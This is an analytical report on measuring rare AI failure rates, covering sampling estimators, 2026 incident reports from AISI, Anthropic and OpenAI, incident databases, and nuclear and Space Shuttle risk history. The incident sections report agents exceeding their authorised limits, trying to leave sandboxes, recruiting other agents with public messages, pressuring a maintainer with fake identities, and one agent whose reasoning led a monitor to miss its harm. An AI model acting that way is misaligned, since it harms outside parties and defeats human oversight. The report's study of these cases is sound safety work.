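Savings also shrank as the events became more complicated. For events with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token GPT-2 answers, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true rate after about 1,100 runs of the altered model, compared with 92 million of the original. When the event required three particular tokens, the saving was at most 35-fold once Yang and colleagues included the computation used to train the altered copy. For one such event, which occurred about once in 390 runs, their method took about 60 times as much computation as counting. They report that an earlier method, by Angell and colleagues, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting for actual harmful outputs with rates around 1 in 10,000.

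Dorman and colleagues estimated how often a model trained on children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Some of their estimates are for rates far too low to measure by direct sampling, and nobody has independently checked those. Some of the rarest estimates changed by nearly 100% when the simulation ran twice as long. Yang and colleagues later tested the method on events with known rates and found that it recorded no events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, though they were comparing it with a method of their own.

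Wang and colleagues measured their 2.6% error, which looks the most precise, against reference rates that were uncertain by about 28% either way. Attacks succeeded in 5% to 25% of cases, so the event was not rare in their data. The rate became small only when they multiplied it by an assumed share of attackers, such as 1 in 1,000. Because their score detects a stand-in for the real failure, they also use labelled examples to fit a correction, which equals the real failure rate divided by the stand-in's rate. Anyone with enough labelled data to fit this correction well has nearly measured the failure rate already. Their test on images of handwritten digits is more convincing, with a million direct samples per image. The best version's average error was about 0.3% of the average rate, but that rate was fairly high, at about 1 in 250.

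Reichherzer and colleagues studied realistic failures, in this case security flaws in code written by a model fine-tuned to avoid them. Their results show the problem of failures A and B in practice. For one programming task, the versions in which failure was common never made the fine-tuned model's particular mistakes, and importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low. Extrapolation came within a third of the direct count for that task, but it missed widely elsewhere, with one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. Some of the direct counts were also small, and a count of five leaves the true rate uncertain by a factor of two or three either way. An auditor without the direct count couldn't have told which estimates to trust.

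### One model under one set of conditions

All these estimates assume that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of queries and never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They point out that attackers may adapt to a particular model and that users may put it to new uses. Wang and colleagues tested one such change by applying a correction fitted to one style of attack to another style, and the error was about 42%. It fell to 2.9% after they refitted the correction to data from the new style, which a developer can do only after seeing the new conditions.

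Extrapolating to a larger number of similar queries is therefore much safer than extrapolating to different ones. Developers can reduce the difference between test queries and real ones by testing on samples of real use and updating the forecast after release, as Jones and colleagues suggest. This would help with gradual changes, but samples of past use won't include attacks that nobody has tried yet.

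Another gap is that the new estimators worked with short answers, often of 10 to 100 tokens, while an agent may produce many thousands of tokens in one run. In importance sampling, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its tokens, so small differences compound. If the original model were 5% more likely than the altered one to choose each token of some failure, the run's weight would be about 11 after 50 tokens and over 10²¹ after 1,000, enough for that one run to outweigh all the others.

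These methods also estimate only the failures that someone has defined in advance, such as data deletion. Some of them need more access than most outsiders have to a commercial frontier model. Yang and colleagues alter the model's parameters, and Reichherzer and colleagues need the full token probabilities of two versions of it. Dorman and colleagues say their method needs only the model's answers, so outsiders could apply it through an ordinary online service.

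When the assumptions hold, the measured failure rate is valuable for forecasting how often that model will fail. If a developer knows that a model fails on average once in a billion runs, and expects three billion independent runs next year, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3. The chance of a year without failures is then 5%, and the only remaining uncertainty is aleatory. But even a rate measured over a hundred billion runs describes only one model, which limits its use in a forecast about next year's frontier systems.

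## Incident reports and incident databases

Incident reports cover models from several developers and record what AI agents did to real people and systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each disclosed that agents had acted outside their authorised limits during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and AISI also published how many runs they had examined. Most AI incident reports don't include a total like this, so these two disclosures are unusually good data on how often frontier agents exceed their limits.

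### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concerns an evaluation in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, though AISI found no resulting harm. The rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 15% if the runs were independent. But the models differed a lot:

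| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10 to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1 to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |

The 8% rate is therefore a poor forecast for any one of these models. A deterministic model that used this rate would predict 10 incidents in another 122 runs. At the observed rates, Mythos 5 would produce about 26 incidents in that many runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol would produce three or four.

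If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behaviour and all runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. However, the runs were not independent. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in the ten runs and says most came from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it left.

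The intervals in the table are therefore too narrow. For example, with a correlation of 0.1 between runs, the 43 Mythos 5 runs would have an effective sample size of about eight. Two incidents in eight independent runs would give an interval of 3% to 65%.

The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, although other agents acted the same way with correct instructions. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, rightly warns against reading these numbers as a failure rate for commercial AI.

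The 122 runs also all come from the evaluation in which the incident happened, so using them as the denominator can overstate the rate. If AISI had done 19 other comparable evaluations of the same size without an incident, the rate across all 20 would be 0.4%. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, but it says its other evaluations already have tighter network controls, so they may not be comparable.

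AISI claims that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new. One case is enough to prove that a behaviour is possible, but it can set a rough lower limit on the rate only if the number of runs is known. For example, one incident in 35 independent runs suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol does this at least once in 1,400 runs under those conditions.

### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs count as three incidents because four of them, all with Claude Opus 4.7, involved the same organisation.

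Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times higher, even though Mythos 5 accounted for most of AISI's cases and one of Anthropic's three incidents. At least three differences between the two sets of runs contribute to the gap.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models in its own evaluations reached the internet because of a misconfiguration, while AISI had deliberately given models internet access. In both cases the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

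The two organisations also counted different things. AISI counted attempts, the most serious of which failed, while Anthropic counted runs that gained access to someone else's systems. Anthropic's definition might exclude most of the ten attempts AISI counted.

Exposure probably matters most. Anthropic reviewed every run that it thought might have had internet access, but a run could produce this kind of incident only if the connection worked and the model had a reason to look beyond its assigned target. If only 73 of the 141,006 runs had met those conditions, Anthropic's rate would have been the same as AISI's. Anthropic did not publish how many runs met them.

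In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic also widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The resulting rate is about one run in 69 million. The denominator is about 3,400 times larger than before, but nearly all the added transcripts came from activities in which this kind of incident was much less likely.

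All four incidents occurred in environments built by the same outside partner. Anthropic believes that none would have happened if those environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The open connection was a shared cause, and closing it would bring the number of such incidents close to zero without making the models any safer. After that fix, applying last year's incident rate to next year's runs would overestimate the number of incidents.

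### Did newer models respond better?

In its July report, Anthropic noted that the three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, recognised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

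The warning was justified because, even if a model's age made no difference, there would be a one in three chance that the only model to stop was the newest. The three models also faced different tasks and different evidence.

Replays of the session further weaken the evidence for the pattern. Anthropic restarted the internal model many times from the point at which it had recognised a real company's name, and let it continue for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these replays. If the original run had gone like most of the replays, all three models would have carried on and there would have been no pattern.

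The 5.5% doesn't measure how often the model would have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, its chance of stopping within 120 actions would have been about even. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

Being able to replay an incident is still an advantage over most fields, since investigators can't rerun an air crash from a minute before impact. But another Claude model had to make up the outside systems' responses, and each replay began with a long record of earlier misbehaviour by the model under study, which may have encouraged more of it.

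Anthropic also built simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them from the start. The table gives the share of runs in which each model took at least one severely harmful action during a hacking exercise, and the share in which it tried to leave its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. The models are listed roughly in order of age.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
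| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox results support the idea that newer models behave better, but in the hacking exercise Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did. Both sets of rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, since an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run of the hacking exercise, the model also seemed to believe, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way.

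The hacking results also give a rough idea of how strongly runs of the same model are correlated. If each model did 150 runs, the correlation is about 0.2, and all 1,200 runs provide about as much information about the average model as 40 independent runs. Without Mythos 5, which is unusual, the correlation falls to about 0.03, and the remaining 1,050 runs provide about as much information as 170 independent runs. All eight models also come from one company, so the runs provide even less information about frontier models in general.

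### One event or seven hundred?

OpenAI's incident raises the question of what to count as one case. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident in August. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

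If the agents had decided independently, 700 out of 1,200 would give a precise estimate of the participation rate, 58% with a 95% interval of about 56 to 61%. But agents that exchange messages can recruit each other. If the correlation between any two agents' decisions was 0.5, the effective sample size was about two. About 500 agents did not take part, so the correlation was less than perfect, but we can't infer from the number of participants how likely an attack was to begin.

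For most forecasts, it is better to treat this as one event with 700 participants. Suppose such events follow a Poisson distribution with an average of one a year, and that each involves S agents. The number of agents involved in a year then has

mean = E[S]

variance = E[S²]

where E means the average. If S is always 700, both the mean and the standard deviation are 700, and there is a 37% chance of a year with no attack at all. Someone who instead treated the 700 agents as 700 independent incidents would forecast between about 650 and 750 incidents a year with 95% confidence, and would consider a quiet year practically impossible. A deterministic model would return 700 either way.

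The larger number is still useful for other purposes. A security team that has to contain an attack needs to know that hundreds of agents may take part, and an estimate of the damage might depend on how many took part.

Anthropic tested whether its own models would do the same in a simplified simulation, where agents could find other agents' notes on how to attack a fake Hugging Face. None of its eight production models attacked it. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to be more willing to cheat for reward attacked in 38% of runs (error bar about 26 to 52%).

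That error bar is about what 50 runs would give. If the production models also did about 50 runs each, a result of zero is compatible with a rate of up to 6% per run. Much smaller rates would matter when many agents work at once. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one in a thousand chance of starting an attack, the chance that at least one did would be 70%, and others might then join in.

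### Who looked, and when

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people search. OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, explicitly in response, and found its first three incidents the next day. In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Casar pointed out that the earliest of these had gone undetected for about three months (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review.

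AISI published its report on 4 August, so all three organisations disclosed incidents within about two weeks. Counting incidents by disclosure date would show a surge in the summer of 2026, but Anthropic's incidents had begun in January. The same agents could have been behaving the same way before July without anyone counting the incidents.

Statisticians sometimes use two searches to estimate how many cases both have missed. If the first finds n₁ cases, the second n₂, and m cases appear in both, the estimated total is

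n₁ × n₂ / m

Anthropic's first search found three incidents. Its second search, of 481 million transcripts, found those three and one more. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would suggest that no incidents are missing if the searches were independent. They were not, because Anthropic ran both, already knew about all four incidents before the second, and used Claude to review the transcripts.

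Anthropic's tests show how such reviews can fail. One of its monitors, an AI model that looks for dangerous behaviour in transcripts, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning that leads a model to cause harm may also lead a monitor to miss it, so the missed incidents are unlikely to be a random sample of all incidents.

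According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions in training or evaluations between July and October, and about half of these reached an outside party. Its writer, an executive at the security company Mitiga, puts the true number at over 80 by his own tally. He has a commercial interest in a high count, but the gap also shows how much the total depends on what people choose to include.

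Disclosure was often slow. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police that went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm another. The typical delay is probably longer, because lists leave out incidents that haven't been discovered yet. A September incident that takes 200 days to discover, for example, can't appear in a list compiled in October. For the same reason, any list will undercount incidents in its most recent months.

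Voluntary disclosure also makes careful companies look worse. A developer that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none, and a developer with no published incidents may not have looked. Independent reviewers could reduce this bias. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks, and AISI also plans a METR review. METR investigated the OpenAI case too, so any weakness in its methods could affect all three reviews.

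### Why large databases don't enlarge the sample

With so few well-documented cases, it is tempting to turn to public databases. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, and the OECD's monitor lists thousands of cases from the international news. The number of reports they receive depends on three things:

expected reports = exposure × hazard × chance of a report

A risk forecast needs the hazard, which is the number of incidents per unit of use. The total in the AI Incident Database rose from 149 in 2023 to 215 in 2024, an increase of 44%. If people used AI twice as much in 2024 and reporting didn't change, the hazard fell by 28%. If use stayed the same and an incident became 44% more likely to be reported, the hazard didn't change. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that such explanations can't be told apart without a denominator.

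Two-thirds of that increase also came from one category, deliberate misuse of AI, which rose from 39 incidents to 83. Failures of the AI systems themselves rose from 34 to 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few of these incidents provide much evidence about frontier models. A database can add a thousand reports of deepfakes and biased hiring tools without covering any more frontier training runs, and a hundred reports about one frontier model provide evidence about only that model.

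Santoro considers driverless cars the one area of AI where the problem largely doesn't arise, because regulators can count both crashes and miles. In hospitals, the denominator could be the number of model outputs, clinical decisions made with the model's help, or patient visits in which AI is active. One hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same number of injuries could give rates that differ more than a hundredfold, depending on which denominator is used. Santoro has advised a project by the AI Incident Database, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact that tries to separate exposure from hazard. The project sorts types of incident into phases, from rare to widespread, using estimates of the rate of harm and the scale of deployment.

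A framework of this kind did badly when researchers checked it against better data. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues borrowed six phases from epidemic surveillance. They inferred which phase driverless-car incidents were in from the AI Incident Database alone, then compared the results with California's mandatory reports. Agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062. If chance alone gave 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.062 would mean 53%.

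Experts who read the same data did recover changes that the statistics had missed, so the database had some value. But driverless cars were the favourable case, because the researchers had mandatory records to check against. Abraham and colleagues found a single lasting rise in deepfake risk, beginning in March 2022, but they had no such records for deepfakes, so nobody can check whether the hazard itself rose then.

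Database maintainers also have to decide what counts as one incident and when it happened. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) combines Anthropic's first three incidents into a single entry dated 1 September, although they happened between April and July. The same events could count as one entry, three incidents or six runs, and a monthly chart based on the entry's date would put them in the wrong month.

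Counting only serious incidents would help only if people agreed on which ones are serious. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the harm in ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near matches, was 0.31, which by convention is only "fair". Ten incidents is a small sample. The tracker's usual ratings come from a language model, and several models matched the final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. Using a language model to review incidents can therefore make ratings cheaper and more consistent, but it doesn't resolve disagreement about what counts as severe.

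### Forecasting the number of reports

One forecast uses a Poisson regression to fit a trend to the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database, giving more weight to recent years. Its median forecast rises from 215 incidents in 2024 to 1,902 in 2030 (90% interval roughly 1,250 to 2,500).

Almost all of that uncertainty comes from not knowing whether the trend will continue. If the expected number were known to be 1,902, Poisson variation alone would put the result between about 1,830 and 1,975 in 90% of cases.

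Past years show that this is far from certain. Using only earlier data, the method predicted 91 incidents for 2022 (the actual total was 98), 120 for 2023 (actual 149) and 204 for 2024 (actual 215). If the average for 2023 had been 120, a Poisson model would give less than a 1% chance of 149 or more. To allow for this, the forecasters used wider intervals than the Poisson model's and tuned their width until all three years fell inside. But three successes out of three are weak evidence even without tuning, because intervals that cover only 37% of years would contain all three 5% of the time.

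The method also adjusts its forecasts to prevent falls in the total, so it can't predict a fall caused by an effective safety measure or by journalists losing interest. It may still help someone estimate how many reports a regulator will have to read in 2030, but it does not forecast the chance that a frontier system will cause a serious incident.

### Control incidents and near misses

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the controls that ensure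 human oversight. A near miss is an event that didn't become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A shared definition would make developers' counts easier to compare, because the same event can now fall into different categories. AISI's ten runs would probably count as control incidents, because the agents exceeded the limits of their task. Eurasia Review notes that the OECD uses "incident" only for cases with actual harm and "hazard" for those that could plausibly lead to harm. Under those definitions, most of the ten runs would be hazards.

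The new definition leaves some cases unresolved. It excludes actions that an adversary has directed, for example by planting hidden instructions for the agent to find. Some of AISI's agents used instructions that an earlier agent had left. Whether their actions count as uninstructed depends on whether another agent can be an adversary, and the same question arises for many of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack. The definition also refers to "one or more agents", which suggests counting a joint attack as one incident.

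The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that the agencies ask organisations to share details of control incidents and near misses with two government centres, and with the public where appropriate. This could provide many more cases than the published reports do, but it would not by itself provide rates, because a rate also requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Since sharing is voluntary, the organisations that take part may differ from those that don't.

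Reports need a common format as well. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* covers a workshop with more than 400 participants that recommended standard formats for documenting incidents, among other measures. Participants also noted that an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. A developer that doesn't keep full records may be unable to do replays like Anthropic's, and would then have only one sample of the system's behavior for each incident.

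Near misses are attractive because they are more common than incidents, and the nuclear industry has long used them to estimate the risk of accidents. The calculation multiplies two numbers:

incident rate = near-miss rate × share of near misses that become incidents

Suppose a developer records 40 near misses and no incidents in a million independent runs. The 95% upper limit on the share of near misses that become incidents is then about 7%. Multiplying this by the near-miss rate of 40 per million runs gives an upper limit of about 3 incidents per million runs, the same as the rule of three gives without using the near misses.

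The near misses therefore improve the estimate only if the developer can learn from another source what share of them safeguards stop. If separate tests had shown that safeguards stop 99% of near misses, the estimate would be 0.4 incidents per million runs. For AI agents, that share is hard to measure in advance. In AISI's most serious case, the safeguard was a volunteer maintaining a public software project, who refused to approve an agent's malicious code even after the agent used fake identities to pressure the volunteer.

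## The record of nuclear power and spaceflight

Nuclear engineers had the same shortage of cases in the early 1970s. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year counts as one) without melting any fuel. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk of up to 1.5% per reactor-year. At 1.5%, 100 reactors would have more than one meltdown a year on average. The engineers therefore tried to calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and people. NASA's managers and engineers also had very few flights from which to estimate the risk of losing a Space Shuttle. Both technologies have since had disasters, so we can compare the estimates with what happened.

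### Building a probability out of parts

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, took three years and about four million dollars. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed it. It mainly considered core melts, in which the fuel overheats and melts, because only melting fuel could release large amounts of radioactivity.

The study used diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Because engineers have data on the parts, they can estimate how often a system will fail even if it has never failed before.

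Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling has two pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and one power supply with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the power does. If these failures are independent, the probability is about

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011

The event tree multiplies this by the rate of pipe breaks:

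0.001 × 0.0011 ≈ 1 in 900,000 per reactor-year

An engineer who forgot that the pumps share a power supply would get 1 in 10 million.

WASH-1400 estimated the probabilities of thousands of accident paths. Its total was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

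### The dispute over the margin of error

Critics attacked the study, and the Commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) supported the method but found many faults in how the study had applied it. They couldn't tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but were certain that the uncertainty was larger than a factor of five.

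Some errors in WASH-1400 made reactors look too dangerous. The study gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident, as operators did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Other errors, including a poor treatment of failures with a shared cause, made reactors look too safe. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also objected that risk assessments assume fewer mistakes by plant workers than operating experience shows.

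The control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, are the clearest example. The study needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, and each rod had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the rods are independent, the answer is 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If one rod failure in 100 has a cause that disables all the rods, it is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). The study treated these as the lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

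√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The ordinary average of the same two bounds is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher. Nothing in the data favoured one average over the other, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the degree of arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

They also objected that the study had examined only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences. Many of the 98 lacked an automatic pump shutoff that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely in one of the two examined.

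Understating the uncertainty also makes the expected number of accidents too low. The 1 in 20,000 was a median, and the study used a log-normal distribution for its uncertainty, which has a long tail of high values. If the 90% range extends a factor of five either side of the median, the mean is about 1 in 12,000. If the factor is really 20 and the median stays the same, the mean rises to about 1 in 3,800. A deterministic model that used the median would not show this increase.

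Not everyone accepted the criticism. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, by the consulting firm Science Applications, argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high. But it agreed with the critics that the error bars were too small, and put the factor at 13. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and conceded that the peer review had been inadequate.

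### Three Mile Island as a test

Two months later, a minor malfunction shut down a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

WASH-1400 concluded that small leaks, human errors and transients (disturbances that require a shutdown) contributed substantially to the risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that regulators were paying too little attention to this finding. The accident involved all three factors, and the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits it with restoring WASH-1400's credibility.

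The study deserves that credit for its ranking of the dangers, but we can infer much less from the accident about its overall figure. If American reactors had accumulated about 400 reactor-years by then, a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year gave a 2% chance of at least one core melt. At 1 in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the study's range, the chance was about 10%. The accident is therefore evidence for a higher rate, but a single accident can't establish what the rate is.

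The accident may also not have been the kind of core melt that WASH-1400 meant. The study predicted that the molten fuel would eventually penetrate the concrete floor of the containment building. At Three Mile Island the fuel stayed inside the steel reactor vessel, and little radioactivity escaped.

### Counting meltdowns

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 melted a large part of the core in five reactors, three of them at Fukushima. A small part of the fuel also melted at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and in two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, which brings the total to at least eight.

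| What counts as a case | Cases | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accident with a large release of radioactivity | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 2,800 |
| Accident with a severe core melt | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| Reactor with a severe core melt | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |
| Reactor with any melted fuel | 8 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 1,300 |

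The definition alone changes the rate fourfold. The intervals assume independent cases, but a single tsunami caused three of the meltdowns, so the last two intervals are too narrow.

At WASH-1400's rate, we would expect one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an 8% chance of three or more and a 0.4% chance of five or more. Counting Fukushima as three independent cases brings the total to five, which could be taken to refute the estimate, while counting it as one brings the total to three, which is suggestive evidence at most. One is the better count, as with the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack, because the three reactors failed together.

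The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because WASH-1400 covered only American water-cooled reactors of the 1970s, and Chernobyl had a very different design. The United States alone has had one severe core melt in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. That gives a 95% interval from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year, which includes both the study's estimate and rates 20 times higher. Restricting the count to similar reactors makes the comparison fairer but leaves too few cases to test the estimate.

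Model-based estimates can also fall below counted rates because a model covers only the failures its makers thought of, in a plant they assume matches its design. WASH-1400 considered tsunamis and judged their risk negligible, since designers had to allow for the largest waves they expected. The tsunami at Fukushima was more than twice as high as the one the plant's owner had planned for.

### Learning from events that stopped short

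In precursor analysis, reactor analysts use event trees and fault trees to calculate how likely each near miss was to become an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency coolant pump found to have been broken for some time.

Suppose this happens in the simplified reactor above, and one pump had been broken for six months. During that time, the cooling would have failed if either the other pump or the power had failed, which has a probability of about 1.1%. The probability of a core melt in those six months was then

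0.5 × 0.001 × 0.011 ≈ 1 in 180,000

That is ten times the normal risk for such a period. If the cooling pipe had broken while everything else was in order, the probability of a core melt would have been 0.0011, or about 1 in 900. Analysts add up these probabilities and divide by the exposure:

estimated rate = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …) / reactor-years

About one in 900 such pipe breaks would therefore be expected to lead to a core melt. If pipes turned out to break ten times as often as assumed, the estimated rate of core melts would rise about tenfold before any fuel had melted.

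Lewis and colleagues made a similar calculation for the emergency shutdown system. It had failed once in a test, at a reactor in Germany, in 659 reactor-years of experience. With monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the chance that the system was out of order at a random moment was

(1/659) × (2/52) ≈ 1 in 17,000

This was four to five times WASH-1400's estimate, and it came from a failure that harmed nobody.

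The method's weakness is that its probabilities still come from a model. If the model omits the shared power supply, every precursor will look less dangerous than it was. In 1982, a precursor study involving Science Applications concluded that WASH-1400's probabilities were too low, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied that the new estimate was too high by a factor of 30. Precursor analysis gave analysts many more events to work with, but they still disagreed about how often reactor cores melt.

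People can also take a near miss as a sign of safety. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes several near misses before BP's 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew ignored them and hoped the well, which had not yet failed catastrophically, would not do so while they were in charge.

### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the risk of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lower ones. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one.

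The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger was destroyed. With 95% confidence, that record ruled out only risks above about 12% per flight. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers' estimate of 1 loss in 100 flights was right, and over 99.9% if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, so the safe flights barely helped to decide between them. The loss of Challenger was far more informative because it was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate.

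There had been near misses too. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and a seal of this kind later failed and destroyed Challenger. The gas had once eroded a seal a third of the way through, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong.

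NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68, with a 95% interval of about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%, compared with about one in a million if the risk had been 1 in 100,000. The record is therefore consistent with the engineers' estimate. Even after 30 years of flights, the average risk is still uncertain by a factor of nearly 30, and the risk probably changed as NASA modified the Shuttle.

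Better methods had been available. WASH-1400 took its diagrams partly from NASA. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s but began to back away from them because the numbers were so uncertain. Even an uncertain calculation would have shown the managers which assumptions they needed to reach an estimate of 1 in 100,000.

### Rules that apply whatever the probability

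Bartel describes how reactor designers originally listed "credible" accidents, now called design-basis accidents, and had to show that the plant could cope with them. The list included loss of outside electrical power but not a meteor strike. These requirements are deterministic, meaning they don't depend on calculated probabilities. Designers analyze the plant under pessimistic assumptions, such as the worst single equipment failure on top of the original accident, and the design either passes or fails.

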